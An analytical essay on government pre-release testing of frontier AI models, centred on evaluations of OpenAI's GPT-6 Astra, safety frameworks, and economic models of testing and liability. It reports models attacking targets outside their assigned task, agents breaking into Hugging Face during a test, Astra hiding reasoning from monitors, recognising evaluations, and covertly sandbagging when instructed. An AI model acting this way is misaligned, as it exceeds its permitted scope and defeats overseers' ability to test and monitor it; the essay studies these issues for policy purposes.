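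OpenAI's own tests had produced more favourable results. In one, the company gave the models hacking problems that were extremely hard or impossible and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. This result and the institute's can both be correct, because the tests used different scenarios. The comparison is still good evidence for outside testing, because a second group found behaviour that the developer's own test had missed.

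OpenAI released the model on 3 September, the day it published the card, and announced no change in response to this finding. Six days later it revised the card's discussion of OpenAI's own tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The institute's result illustrates that point, although the card doesn't give it as the reason for the revision.

The institute also examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It found that Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person up to about 31 minutes without writing any reasoning down, while the limit for GPT-5.6 Sol was problems that would take a person under 4 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model hide incriminating reasoning from a monitor.

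This finding had slightly more influence. OpenAI cited the mathematics result in its own discussion, prominently told readers that Astra had become harder to monitor, and said that without new evidence of good behaviour it would not accept further decline beyond a limit it did not specify. It released Astra because its other tests indicated that the model respected restrictions better than its predecessor, but the supply-chain result raises doubts about this.

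Testing time was again short, and the institute couldn't finish testing Astra's monitorability on long tasks with tools. It also didn't directly test whether the model evades monitors. It warned that some of the mathematics problems might have appeared in the training data, which would inflate the result.

### Did any test change a release?

Suppose a developer plans to launch on 1 June. On 20 May a government tester reports a universal jailbreak for biology, and the developer, citing the report, postpones the launch to 20 June and rebuilds its classifier. Everyone would agree that the test changed the decision. To reach the same conclusion about a real case, an outsider needs to know the original plan, what the test found and when, and what the developer did differently. The outsider also needs some reason to think that the developer's own tests would not have led to the same change.

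None of the published cases meets that standard. For ChatGPT Agent, it is clear when the repair was made relative to the report, but the product was already out. The British work on biological safeguards led to many changes, but OpenAI chose not to tie it to an individual launch and gave no sign that either launch date changed.

GPT-6 Astra comes closest, because OpenAI held back parts of its development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI cited its own evidence about Astra's hacking ability and an incident in July, in which its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking test. It had said earlier that its preliminary evaluations couldn't rule out the Critical level. A government may have pressed the same point in private, but the reasons OpenAI published are enough to explain the delay.

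Delays may also be the wrong result to expect from testing. The AI Security Institute says it works with developers to help governments understand the risks and to help companies strengthen their security, and neither purpose requires it to stop a launch. Developers may fix problems beforehand because they know that testing is coming, and that effect would not appear in any report. Testing can also give a hesitant company the confidence to release a model.

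Some of the clearest responses have come from outside the companies. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now. The NCSC could give this warning only because the institute published its findings. If the institute had reported confidentially to OpenAI, the company could have improved the safeguards, but hospitals wouldn't have been warned to update their servers.

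Detailed results are public for only a small fraction of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations and of the more than 30 systems that the AI Security Institute studied in its first two years. The Astra system card includes no CAISI result, despite the centre's agreement with OpenAI. CAISI may have tested the model in a classified setting, tested it and found nothing worth reporting, or not tested it. CAISI's tests of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are part of a separate dispute over how much evidence justifies withdrawing a model.

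The published results are unlikely to be typical of the unpublished ones. Hacking scores like Zero Energy's are easier to publish safely than detailed results on nerve agents. A repaired flaw also reflects well on both the tester and the company, whereas a tester that depends on the company's goodwill for access to its next model has a reason to keep quiet about a warning the company ignored. No developer is publicly known to have overridden a government's objection, but for these reasons that is weak evidence that none has.

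A testing body could keep dangerous details, such as how an attack works, secret and still publish which version of a model it examined, when it reported its findings, and whether the developer then changed a safeguard, a rating or a launch date.

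## From a test result to a release decision

A test can establish that a model is able to break into a company's network, but concluding that the developer should keep the model from the public also requires premises about safeguards, users and alternatives. People who accept the same test result often disagree about those premises.

### From capability to harm

Suppose testers find that a model can write working attacks on the software hospitals use to keep patient records. They tested a version that doesn't refuse requests, so a customer may not be able to get the same help. If the developer's classifiers block nearly every such request and the developer closes the accounts of people who keep trying, the model may be fit to sell even though it has the capability. This doesn't apply if the developer plans to publish the weights.

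The risk also depends heavily on who the users are. A ransomware gang may work at a jailbreak for weeks, while a bored teenager may give up after an hour. A developer that sells only to hospitals has fewer attackers to worry about than one with a free app, though a thief could still take over a hospital's account. Even with attack code, a gang still has to pick a victim, get paid and avoid arrest, and the model may be little help with any of that.

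The gang may also be able to download another model that writes similar attacks, in which case withholding the new one protects hospitals less than the test score suggests. This argument from marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each model raises the number of successful attacks by 3% over the level before it. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised attacks by about a third.

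OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, contains both a fixed baseline and a moving one. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release of a dangerous model does not change the answer. But OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker ones. It would first have to confirm the release rigorously and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

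Finally, withholding a model deprives people of its benefits. For example, a model that can attack hospital software can also help the hospital's own staff find the flaws in it. Delaying release by a month to rebuild a classifier is much easier to justify than withholding the model for good, because people lose only a month of those benefits.

Someone who opposes releasing a model because of its hacking score must believe that the safeguards will fail often enough to matter, that capable and malicious people will use the model, that those people couldn't do as much damage without it, and that the extra damage outweighs what everyone else would gain.

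### Thresholds, if-then commitments and safety cases

Arguing all this from scratch before every launch would be slow, and a company with a finished product and waiting customers is badly placed to do it fairly. By setting a capability threshold, the developer settles part of the argument, namely what would count as dangerous, before it knows how the model will score.

Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model reaches the threshold must have certain protections in place before going further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the full version as a pair of thresholds, one for danger and one for protection. For instance, a developer might promise that if a model solves half of a set of expert hacking tasks, its safeguards must withstand 200 hours of expert attack. If the safeguards fall short, the developer pauses.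 The developer should also explain why that much protection keeps the remaining risk below a maximum it has stated beforehand, and leave a safety margin, since a model's abilities can jump unexpectedly.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. An if-then commitment is a general rule, whereas a safety case has to persuade a reader about a particular system in a particular setting. For frontier models, according to Stelling and colleagues, the argument typically takes one of three forms:

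- Inability: the model can't do the dangerous thing.
- Control: the safeguards would prevent harm even though the model is capable of it.
- Alignment: the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

The simplest argument that a model is safe to release is that it is unable to cause serious harm, but this is also the first argument that stops being true as models improve. Developers then have to rely on tests of their safeguards and on evidence about how the model tends to behave, which is harder to gather and easier to dispute.

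### OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking

OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical, in each field it tracks. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Both thresholds concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A ransomware attack on one hospital would fall far below that.

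For hacking, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to discover and build, without human guidance, working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

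The conditions contain no numbers, so people inside OpenAI must interpret them. OpenAI chooses a warning score for each automated test in advance. Staff run the tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads it and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs deeper testing. Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group may consult outside experts, but the company makes the decision.

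OpenAI went through this process with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in early August 2026 the company could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. Its evidence included an exercise in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. That copy of the browser turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and OpenAI reports that Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also took over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

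Irregular, which also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. It's debatable whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI interpreted the wording cautiously, but a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited Irregular's result to reach the opposite conclusion.

The prescribed consequence is also less definite than it looks. The framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but in 2025 OpenAI had not written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework when Astra arrived, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August.

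According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules, but continued smaller-scale training. OpenAI later said it restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical and six days before it released the model.

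The release was consistent with the Critical rating, which allowed OpenAI to release Astra only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company worked out what would be sufficient in the same weeks that it was judging whether Astra qualified. In safety-case terms, it had given up the inability argument for hacking and was relying on control and alignment.

### How firmly company policies bind

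Many companies have made similar promises on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to stop deploying, and even developing, a model if a dangerous capability emerges before the protections are ready.

The policies are usually worded more loosely than such a list suggests. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. For major steps such as pausing development, most policies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", often without making clear who would make the final decision.

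The criteria are demanding for a young industry. The scores also measure companies' written policies rather than their behavior, so a careful company could score poorly because its policy is vague. But the difficulty of the subject only partly explains the scores, because a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would get 54%.

Vague wording also has legal advantages for developers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a violation is hard to prove if the company promised only to "consider" a pause. Because the law enforces whatever companies choose to promise, it gives them a reason to promise less.

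Anthropic has since moved away from strict if-then rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's earlier policy linked capability levels to the protections each required and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a version it said would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic 2026). The update that took effect in April, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic 2026), provides for written risk reports and outside review of them, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

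The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically replaced hard barriers to release with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself. The objection fairly describes the risk in any safety case whose author also decides whether it succeeds. The case for relying on such arguments is that a rule written years earlier may fit the actual model badly, as OpenAI's experience with its unwritten Critical standard suggests. Much depends on whether outside reviewers see enough evidence to disagree, and on what happens when they do.

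### What a test is worth

A calculation shows how good a test has to be before it should change a release decision. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, given its safeguards and likely users. Releasing it brings a benefit of 10. If it is dangerous, release also does harm of 100, counting only harm that wouldn't have happened anyway. Withholding it brings no benefit and does no harm.

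If the probability of danger is *p*, release is worth 10 − 100*p* on average. This value is positive only when *p* is below 10%. When *p* is 20%, the value is −10, so without a test the developer should withhold the model.

Now suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test clears 20 of the dangerous models and 720 of the safe ones. Of these 740 models, 2.7% (20/740) are dangerous, which is below the 10% threshold, so the developer should release them. Releasing them brings benefits of 7,400 and harm of 2,000, for a net gain of 5,400. The test is therefore worth 5.4 for each of the 1,000 models.

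A test that catches only 60% of dangerous models, with the same false-alarm rate, gives very different results.

| Of 1,000 models | Test that catches 90% | Test that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with a clear result | 20 | 80 |
| Safe models with a clear result | 720 | 720 |
| Chance of danger after a clear result | 2.7% | 10% |
| Value of the test per model | 5.4 | 0 |

With the 60% test, releasing the 800 models that get a clear result would bring benefits of 8,000 and harm of 8,000. The net gain is zero, so the developer would do as well without the test. Between these two cases, each extra percentage point of detection is worth 0.18.

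A test can also do damage if people trust it too much. If it catches half of dangerous models but the developer believes it catches 90%, the developer will release every model with a clear result and lose 1.8 per model on average, which is worse than withholding them all.

An alarm from the 90% test is strong but far from conclusive evidence of danger. It goes off for 180 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, so a model that sets it off has a 69% chance of being dangerous. Full release would then be worth about −59. If restricting the model to selected users cuts the benefit to 4 and the harm from a dangerous model to 5, restricted release after an alarm is worth 4 − 5 × 0.69, or about 0.54. This is slightly better than withholding the model.

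The restricted option also makes the 90% test less valuable. Without a test, restricted release is worth 3 on average, because the 20% chance of danger lowers its value by only 1. Using the 90% test and choosing full release after a clear result raises the average to 5.54. The test now adds about 2.5 instead of 5.4, because the developer already had a fairly good alternative. The standard for full release is also stricter, since it beats restricted release only when the chance of danger is below about 6.3%. The 60% test still adds nothing, because restricted release is the best choice after either result.

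All these numbers are invented, and the conclusions are sensitive to them. If a dangerous model did harm of 1,000 instead of 100, full release would be justified only if the chance of danger were below 1%, and even a clear result from the 90% test would not be enough. People who think the worst outcomes are that bad can therefore accept every test result and still oppose full release. The harm of 5 also holds only if the developer can keep the wrong people out.

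### Why tests miss dangerous models

Nobody can measure a real test's detection rate directly, because that would require a large collection of models already known to be dangerous. Researchers know several reasons the rate may be lower than it looks.

A test can understate a model's abilities if testers fail to draw out what the model can do, a problem called weak elicitation. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better tools and prompts. Refusals can also lower a score. On a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is somewhere in between, and OpenAI used the higher one. Using the higher score catches more dangerous models but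 also causes more false alarms.

Scores can also be too high. Astra got full marks on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another that it recalled.

Short testing windows also make problems harder to detect. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and saw low rates of misbehaviour. It warned that these rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the window was short and the model frequently remarked on being tested.

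Those remarks point to a newer problem, which is that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from safety tests and from real use, and asked whether each was a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest was best at recognising tests.

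The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted or act on it. Evidence on whether recognising a test changes their behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. OpenAI found something similar when it simulated its own staff's coding work. Astra drew about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model had mentioned a test. If Astra had behaved better only because it thought it was being tested, the gap should have shrunk.

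But models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

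Even limited concealment could ruin a good test. Suppose a third of dangerous models recognise the 90% test and hide the behaviour it looks for. The test then catches 90% of the remaining two-thirds, or 60% of all dangerous models, which is the rate at which it becomes worthless in the earlier example.

To hide an ability, a model has to underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from about 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor detected nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

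Astra was following instructions, so this experiment is not evidence that it underperforms on its own initiative. Sandbagging matters for the ratings that depend on low scores. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology and below High in speeding up AI research, and it still relies partly on the inability argument in those fields. Sandbagging casts no doubt on the Critical rating for hacking, because it cannot explain a high score.

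If a model sandbags, OpenAI's policy is to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Testers with access to a model's internals have further options. In one 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model themselves and so knew what to look for.

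### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. An unfinished test keeps a model off the market if the developer must show that the model is safe, but not if the state must show that it is dangerous.

The standard of proof can cause as much harm as the choice of who must meet it. Suppose a noisy test catches 60% of dangerous models but also raises a false alarm on 30% of safe ones. With the earlier numbers, an alarm means a 33% chance of danger. If the government had to show that danger was more likely than not, it would fail, and the developer could release the model at an average loss of 23. If instead the developer had to show that the chance of danger was below 1%, even a clear result from the much better 90% test would not be enough, because it leaves a 2.7% chance of danger. The developer would have to withhold a model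 whose release would be worth 7.3 on average.

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. They hold the weights and training records and employ the staff who know where the model fails, while a government tester may have a week and whatever access the company allows. When the developer must prove safety, withholding evidence hurts its case, whereas it could help if the state had to prove danger.

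No number of tests can establish that a model will never do something dangerous. Officials would probably get more blame for a disaster they had allowed than for a useful product they had delayed, so they might keep asking for one more test. Large companies could afford the extra testing better than small ones. If the government's concern rests on classified information, the developer may not know what it has to disprove.

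These objections are strongest against a rule that demands certainty. A rule could instead require the developer to show that the risk is below a stated level, and the government to answer within a fixed time. The rule would still have to define that level with a number or a clear description, and all 12 company policies that Stelling and colleagues scored were weak on this point.

OpenAI accepted part of this burden when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out a Critical rating. As a precaution, it also treats the model as High in biology, and it says further laboratory studies may change its view. It was less strict about alignment. Apollo's three days of testing settled little, and the British institute ran out of time to test how well people could monitor Astra on long tasks. A rule that required proof of safety would have forced OpenAI to fill those gaps before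 launch or show that its other evidence made up for them. No such rule applied, and OpenAI released the model based on its own tests.

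## The argument for government testing before release

OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra on its own judgement because no American law required a government to test it first. The case for requiring such a test, or at least for making it routine, has six premises:

1. Releasing some models can badly harm people who never chose to use them.
2. Developers bear only part of that harm, race one another and grade their own work.
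3. The harm can be too fast or too permanent for lawsuits to deter or repair.
4. Governments have knowledge and secrets that developers lack.
5. Tests detect enough danger to be worth running.
6. The harm avoided outweighs the delay, the cost and the risk that officials abuse their power.

Anyone who accepts all six premises should want governments to test the most capable models before the public gets them. But some premises are weaker than others, and some support outside testing in general better than government testing in particular.

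### Harm to people who never chose the product

A patient who has never used an AI model may miss an operation because a criminal used one to lock the hospital's computers. Economists call this an externality. The patient had no chance to refuse the product or pick a safer one. If the only harm from a model were bad tax advice to the people who bought it, ordinary consumer law might be enough.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) lists four such harms: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

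Some well-informed people doubt that these harms are likely enough to justify new rules. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the dangers, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have dismissed such fears as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) cites a study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100.

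The premise is only that some releases can do such harm. The British institute's results on its practice networks make that hard to deny for hacking, even though nobody was defending those networks. The evidence on biology is thinner, and people disagree even about what would count as evidence on loss of control. Wide disagreement is a reason to measure, since a good test could change minds on both sides. It also means no single estimate of costs and benefits will satisfy everyone.

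### Developers as judges of their own models

Suppose a release is worth $2 billion, all of which the developer collects, but carries a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society loses on average. If the developer has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $1 billion and its shareholders come out ahead. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that spends an extra month checking may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

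Developers have nevertheless shown more restraint than this example would suggest. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, and OpenAI gave Astra its own highest rating for hacking. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their research, people often found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's decision as an example of a company doing so.

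But a developer can care about some of the harm without weighing all of it. In the economists' calculations, even an unregulated developer runs a trial when the danger looks bad enough, but it does so less readily than a regulator would and exposes more people. A sincere developer can also misjudge its own work. OpenAI's test, for example, did not reveal the supply-chain attacks that Astra attempted in the British institute's simulations.

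This is a good argument for an outside check, but a private auditor could do the checking. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, would require large developers to hire an independent firm every year to audit their compliance with safety rules. In a commentary of the same title, Khan (2026) points out that the company would choose and pay its own auditor, and that hardly any firms are qualified to do the work. The auditor would also check whether the company followed its own safety framework, which may be weak.

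Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. A government agency could rate evaluators on their rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random, and an industry fund could pay the evaluators. These measures would remove most of the conflict of interest, but they would also make private auditing much like a public service.

Khan questions whether a private system is worth building. The American government uses private assessors to check the cloud services it buys because there are too many services for it to check itself. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could test their models itself, perhaps sooner than a private system could. Model versions could still become too many for a small agency to test, so Khan considers a mix of government and private testing reasonable.

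Insurance is another outside check. An insurer that has to pay for damage has a reason to test the model first and to charge less for better safeguards. This could work for frequent, moderate losses such as ransomware claims, where insurers can learn from experience. It works much less well for catastrophes, because an insurer that covers the first $5 billion of a $500 billion disaster pays for only 1% of the damage. Insurers also seem reluctant to cover AI. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude it from corporate policies.

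### Lawsuits after the damage

Liability is the most serious alternative to government testing, because it doesn't require an official to predict anything. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model does has a reason to run the right tests itself, and it knows the model better than anyone. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability works well when developers know far more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment.

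These conditions are least likely to hold in a catastrophe. A company worth $100 billion can't pay $500 billion in damages. The victims may also struggle to prove whose model caused the harm, especially if the attackers combined two models with a stolen hacking tool. A court case takes years, while an engineered virus could spread in weeks, and as Khan writes, liability after such an event "does not undo the event".

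Lawsuits and prompt withdrawal may be enough for most models and most uses, without testing before release, because most harm from AI is neither so fast nor so permanent. The developer of a hosted model can switch it off, companies can repair their software, and even a bad wave of ransomware eventually ends. These remedies are not enough where switching off the model leaves the danger in place, as when a virus goes on spreading, an attacker keeps code the model has already written, or people keep published weights they have downloaded.

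The third premise is therefore sound only for a narrow class of harms, which is a reason to test only the most capable models. OpenAI accepts the premise for that class. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the American testing centre should help prevent harm beforehand, with less reliance on accountability afterwards.

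### An economic model of testing and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares these policies mathematically. The version revised in January 2024 favoured combining mandatory testing with liability, but the 2026 version favours combining it with regulatory approval. This change bears directly on whether a government needs a veto.

Both versions have one developer and two periods. The developer can sell its product to everyone or test it on a small group in the first period, then sell it widely or withdraw it in the second. It collects the whole benefit but bears at most as much harm as any one household. With a million households, it may therefore take into account only about a millionth of the total harm.

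To illustrate the earlier version, suppose a product is worth 10 and has a 10% chance of doing 500 of harm to other people. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect a bill of 50, so it would run a trial first. Now suppose the law caps the bill at the developer's revenue, because companies can go bankrupt. The expected bill falls to 1, so the developer sells to everyone at once.

Mandatory testing fixes this. In the earlier version, a trial on a tiny group is enough to reveal the harm completely. If the trial reveals harm of 500, the developer withdraws the product, because it knows that the capped bill would take all its revenue and that it would suffer a little of the harm itself. If the trial reveals no harm, the developer goes ahead. It makes the correct decision in both cases without needing government approval.

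The policy wastes time when a product is safe enough to release immediately, but the loss is small if the trial is short compared with the product's life. Approval without liability did worse in the version where developers also chose how novel a product to build, because those who wouldn't pay for the harm chose projects that were too risky.

In the 2026 version, the product already exists, so that last problem can't arise. A trial in this version reduces uncertainty without removing it, and the developer and the regulator may still disagree about the danger. Suppose the regulator expects harm of 20 from a product worth 10, while the developer expects harm of 5. The developer goes ahead even under unlimited liability, because it expects to pay only 5.

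The best policy is for the regulator to limit the size of the trial directly and then use the results to approve or forbid wider release. Taxing the developer in advance, based on the regulator's estimate, works only after the trial. Before the trial, the same tax leads developers with different beliefs to run trials of different sizes. The regulator can't set individual rates because it can't observe those beliefs, and a developer would gain by pretending to be more worried than it is.

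The assumptions limit what this proves about frontier AI. The calculation includes only one developer, so it leaves out racing, which probably makes developers less careful than the calculation predicts. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are never more worried than the regulator. They judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so the calculation counts the regulator's refusals as correct even if the regulator is too fearful. They mention the risk that companies will capture their regulator but do not model it.

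The argument assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a trial on 1,000 people does a thousandth of the damage of a release to a million. This is plausible for misinformation but false for biological weapons, where one user may be enough to cause mass harm. The argument also assumes that a release can be reversed. If it can't, the regulator does not consider trials and allows or forbids the product based on what it already believes.

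In the economic argument, testing means limited release to real users, which is closer to Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview than to an evaluation in a government laboratory. A laboratory test avoids some of the difficulty with weapons because the testers aren't terrorists, but it reveals less about how real users behave. The argument therefore supports mandatory staged release more strongly than it supports the kind of testing that the British and American institutes do.

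### What governments know

OpenAI says the federal government has capabilities no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in weapons defence and secure computing facilities. How much these add to testing depends on the threat.

Government testers add the most on nuclear weapons. American law restricts much of the information about weapon design, so a company can't simply hire a physicist to write the test questions, and without a cleared expert it can't tell whether a model's answer is right. But a would-be bomb maker also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply, so the model's knowledge alone may matter less here than for other threats.

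Developers can test for biological weapons risks more easily than for nuclear ones, because much of the relevant science is in journals and they can employ virologists and run their own laboratory studies. The government still knows things that they don't, such as why past weapons programmes failed and which groups are trying to build weapons now, and this helps testers decide which questions matter. The materials for biological weapons are also easier to get than plutonium, so a model's advice could make more of a difference.

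Private testers come closest to replacing the government in testing for hacking ability. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating in this area without citing any government result. Intelligence agencies know about some undisclosed software flaws and the methods of foreign hackers, but a good private team can build a demanding test without that knowledge. So it is a little odd that President Trump's executive order bases its request for early access on hacking ability alone. One good reason for the request is that early warning lets the government repair its own systems and alert hospitals and power companies before a new model reaches attackers.

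The government may hold relevant secrets without being able to use them in a test. Khan argues that the testing centre lacks workable ways to get clearances and to receive classified data from agencies outside the Commerce Department. The government also needs model access, up-to-date testing methods and people with experience at the leading companies. The interagency taskforce and the centre's agreements, which NIST says support classified testing, partly answer this objection. How much classified knowledge is used in the tests isn't public.

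Even when testing requires government secrets, the testers needn't be civil servants. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Involving them would add time and expense, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. The proposal meets much of the second and fourth premises, because the testers would have government knowledge and no stake in the result.

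### Whether testing is worth its cost

Tests miss some dangers, and people may take a passed test as proof of safety. Khan adds that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, although OpenAI's proposal would have the government evaluate both.

The fifth premise still holds because a test can be useful without being good enough to decide a release. The American testers who found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent didn't need to know what proportion of the possible flaws they had found for their work to be useful. A test that finds a serious, fixable flaw in one of every five models may well be worth running, provided nobody treats the other four as certified safe.

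The sixth premise is harder to assess because it depends on quantities that people estimate very differently. The experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, for example, differ by a factor of 100. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion of benefits a year, so a 30-day delay would cost about $800 million. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $200 billion and that testing would halve the chance of one. Someone who puts that chance at 10% without testing would expect testing to save $10 billion, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would expect testing to save $100 million, much less than the cost of the delay.

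The sceptic in this example objects mainly to the delay. If testers work while the developer is finishing its own checks, the delay may shrink to a few days, which would remove most of the objection. OpenAI wants a legal deadline, after which the developer could release the model even if the government hadn't finished testing. Khan objects that this would weaken testing most when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead.

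The direct costs of testing are small by the industry's standards. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected compliance to cost a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. He also expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Releases have since become more frequent than that suggests, though one training run can produce several versions. According to Khan, a draft bill in Congress implies about $100 million a year for the American centre. Khan expects scarce experts to cost more than computing power.

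Even a modest cost might be too much for a start-up. Anthropic therefore proposes covering only developers that have trained a very large model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This protects small companies, but it would also exempt one that built a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed for such a model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense.

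Officials could also abuse the process, for example by delaying a model from a company that had annoyed the president. Money and deadlines don't remove that risk, and its size depends largely on what officials are allowed to do with a test result.

### The extra premise behind a veto

A government that can test a model but not block its release can still tell the developer about flaws, strengthen its own defences, and publish what it found. None of these requires the government to judge the overall risk better than the developer does. If the officials are wrong, the developer can ignore them, and little is lost except time.

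Publishing the result also gives the government some influence over the release. A developer that ignored a public warning would have to justify its decision to customers, and perhaps later to a jury. But Khan thinks that an evaluator without the power to withhold permission amounts to a well-funded red team with a disclosure requirement. An evaluator that keeps its results secret doesn't provide even that disclosure, and ABC News reports that the American centre has stopped publishing its research.

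If the government could also veto a release, the veto would matter only when the developer had seen the test results and still wanted to release a model that the government wanted to stop. A supporter of the veto therefore needs a seventh premise, that the government's refusals in those cases prevent more harm than they cause.

This premise can hold even if the government is wrong in most disagreements. Suppose, using the invented values from the earlier calculation, that each release brings a benefit of 10, a dangerous model does harm of 100, and the two sides disagree about ten models out of 100. If two of the ten are dangerous, forbidding them all prevents harm of 200 and gives up benefits of 100, so the veto is worthwhile even though the government is wrong about the other eight. If a dangerous model did harm of only 20, more than half of the disputed models would have to be dangerous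 for the veto to be worthwhile.

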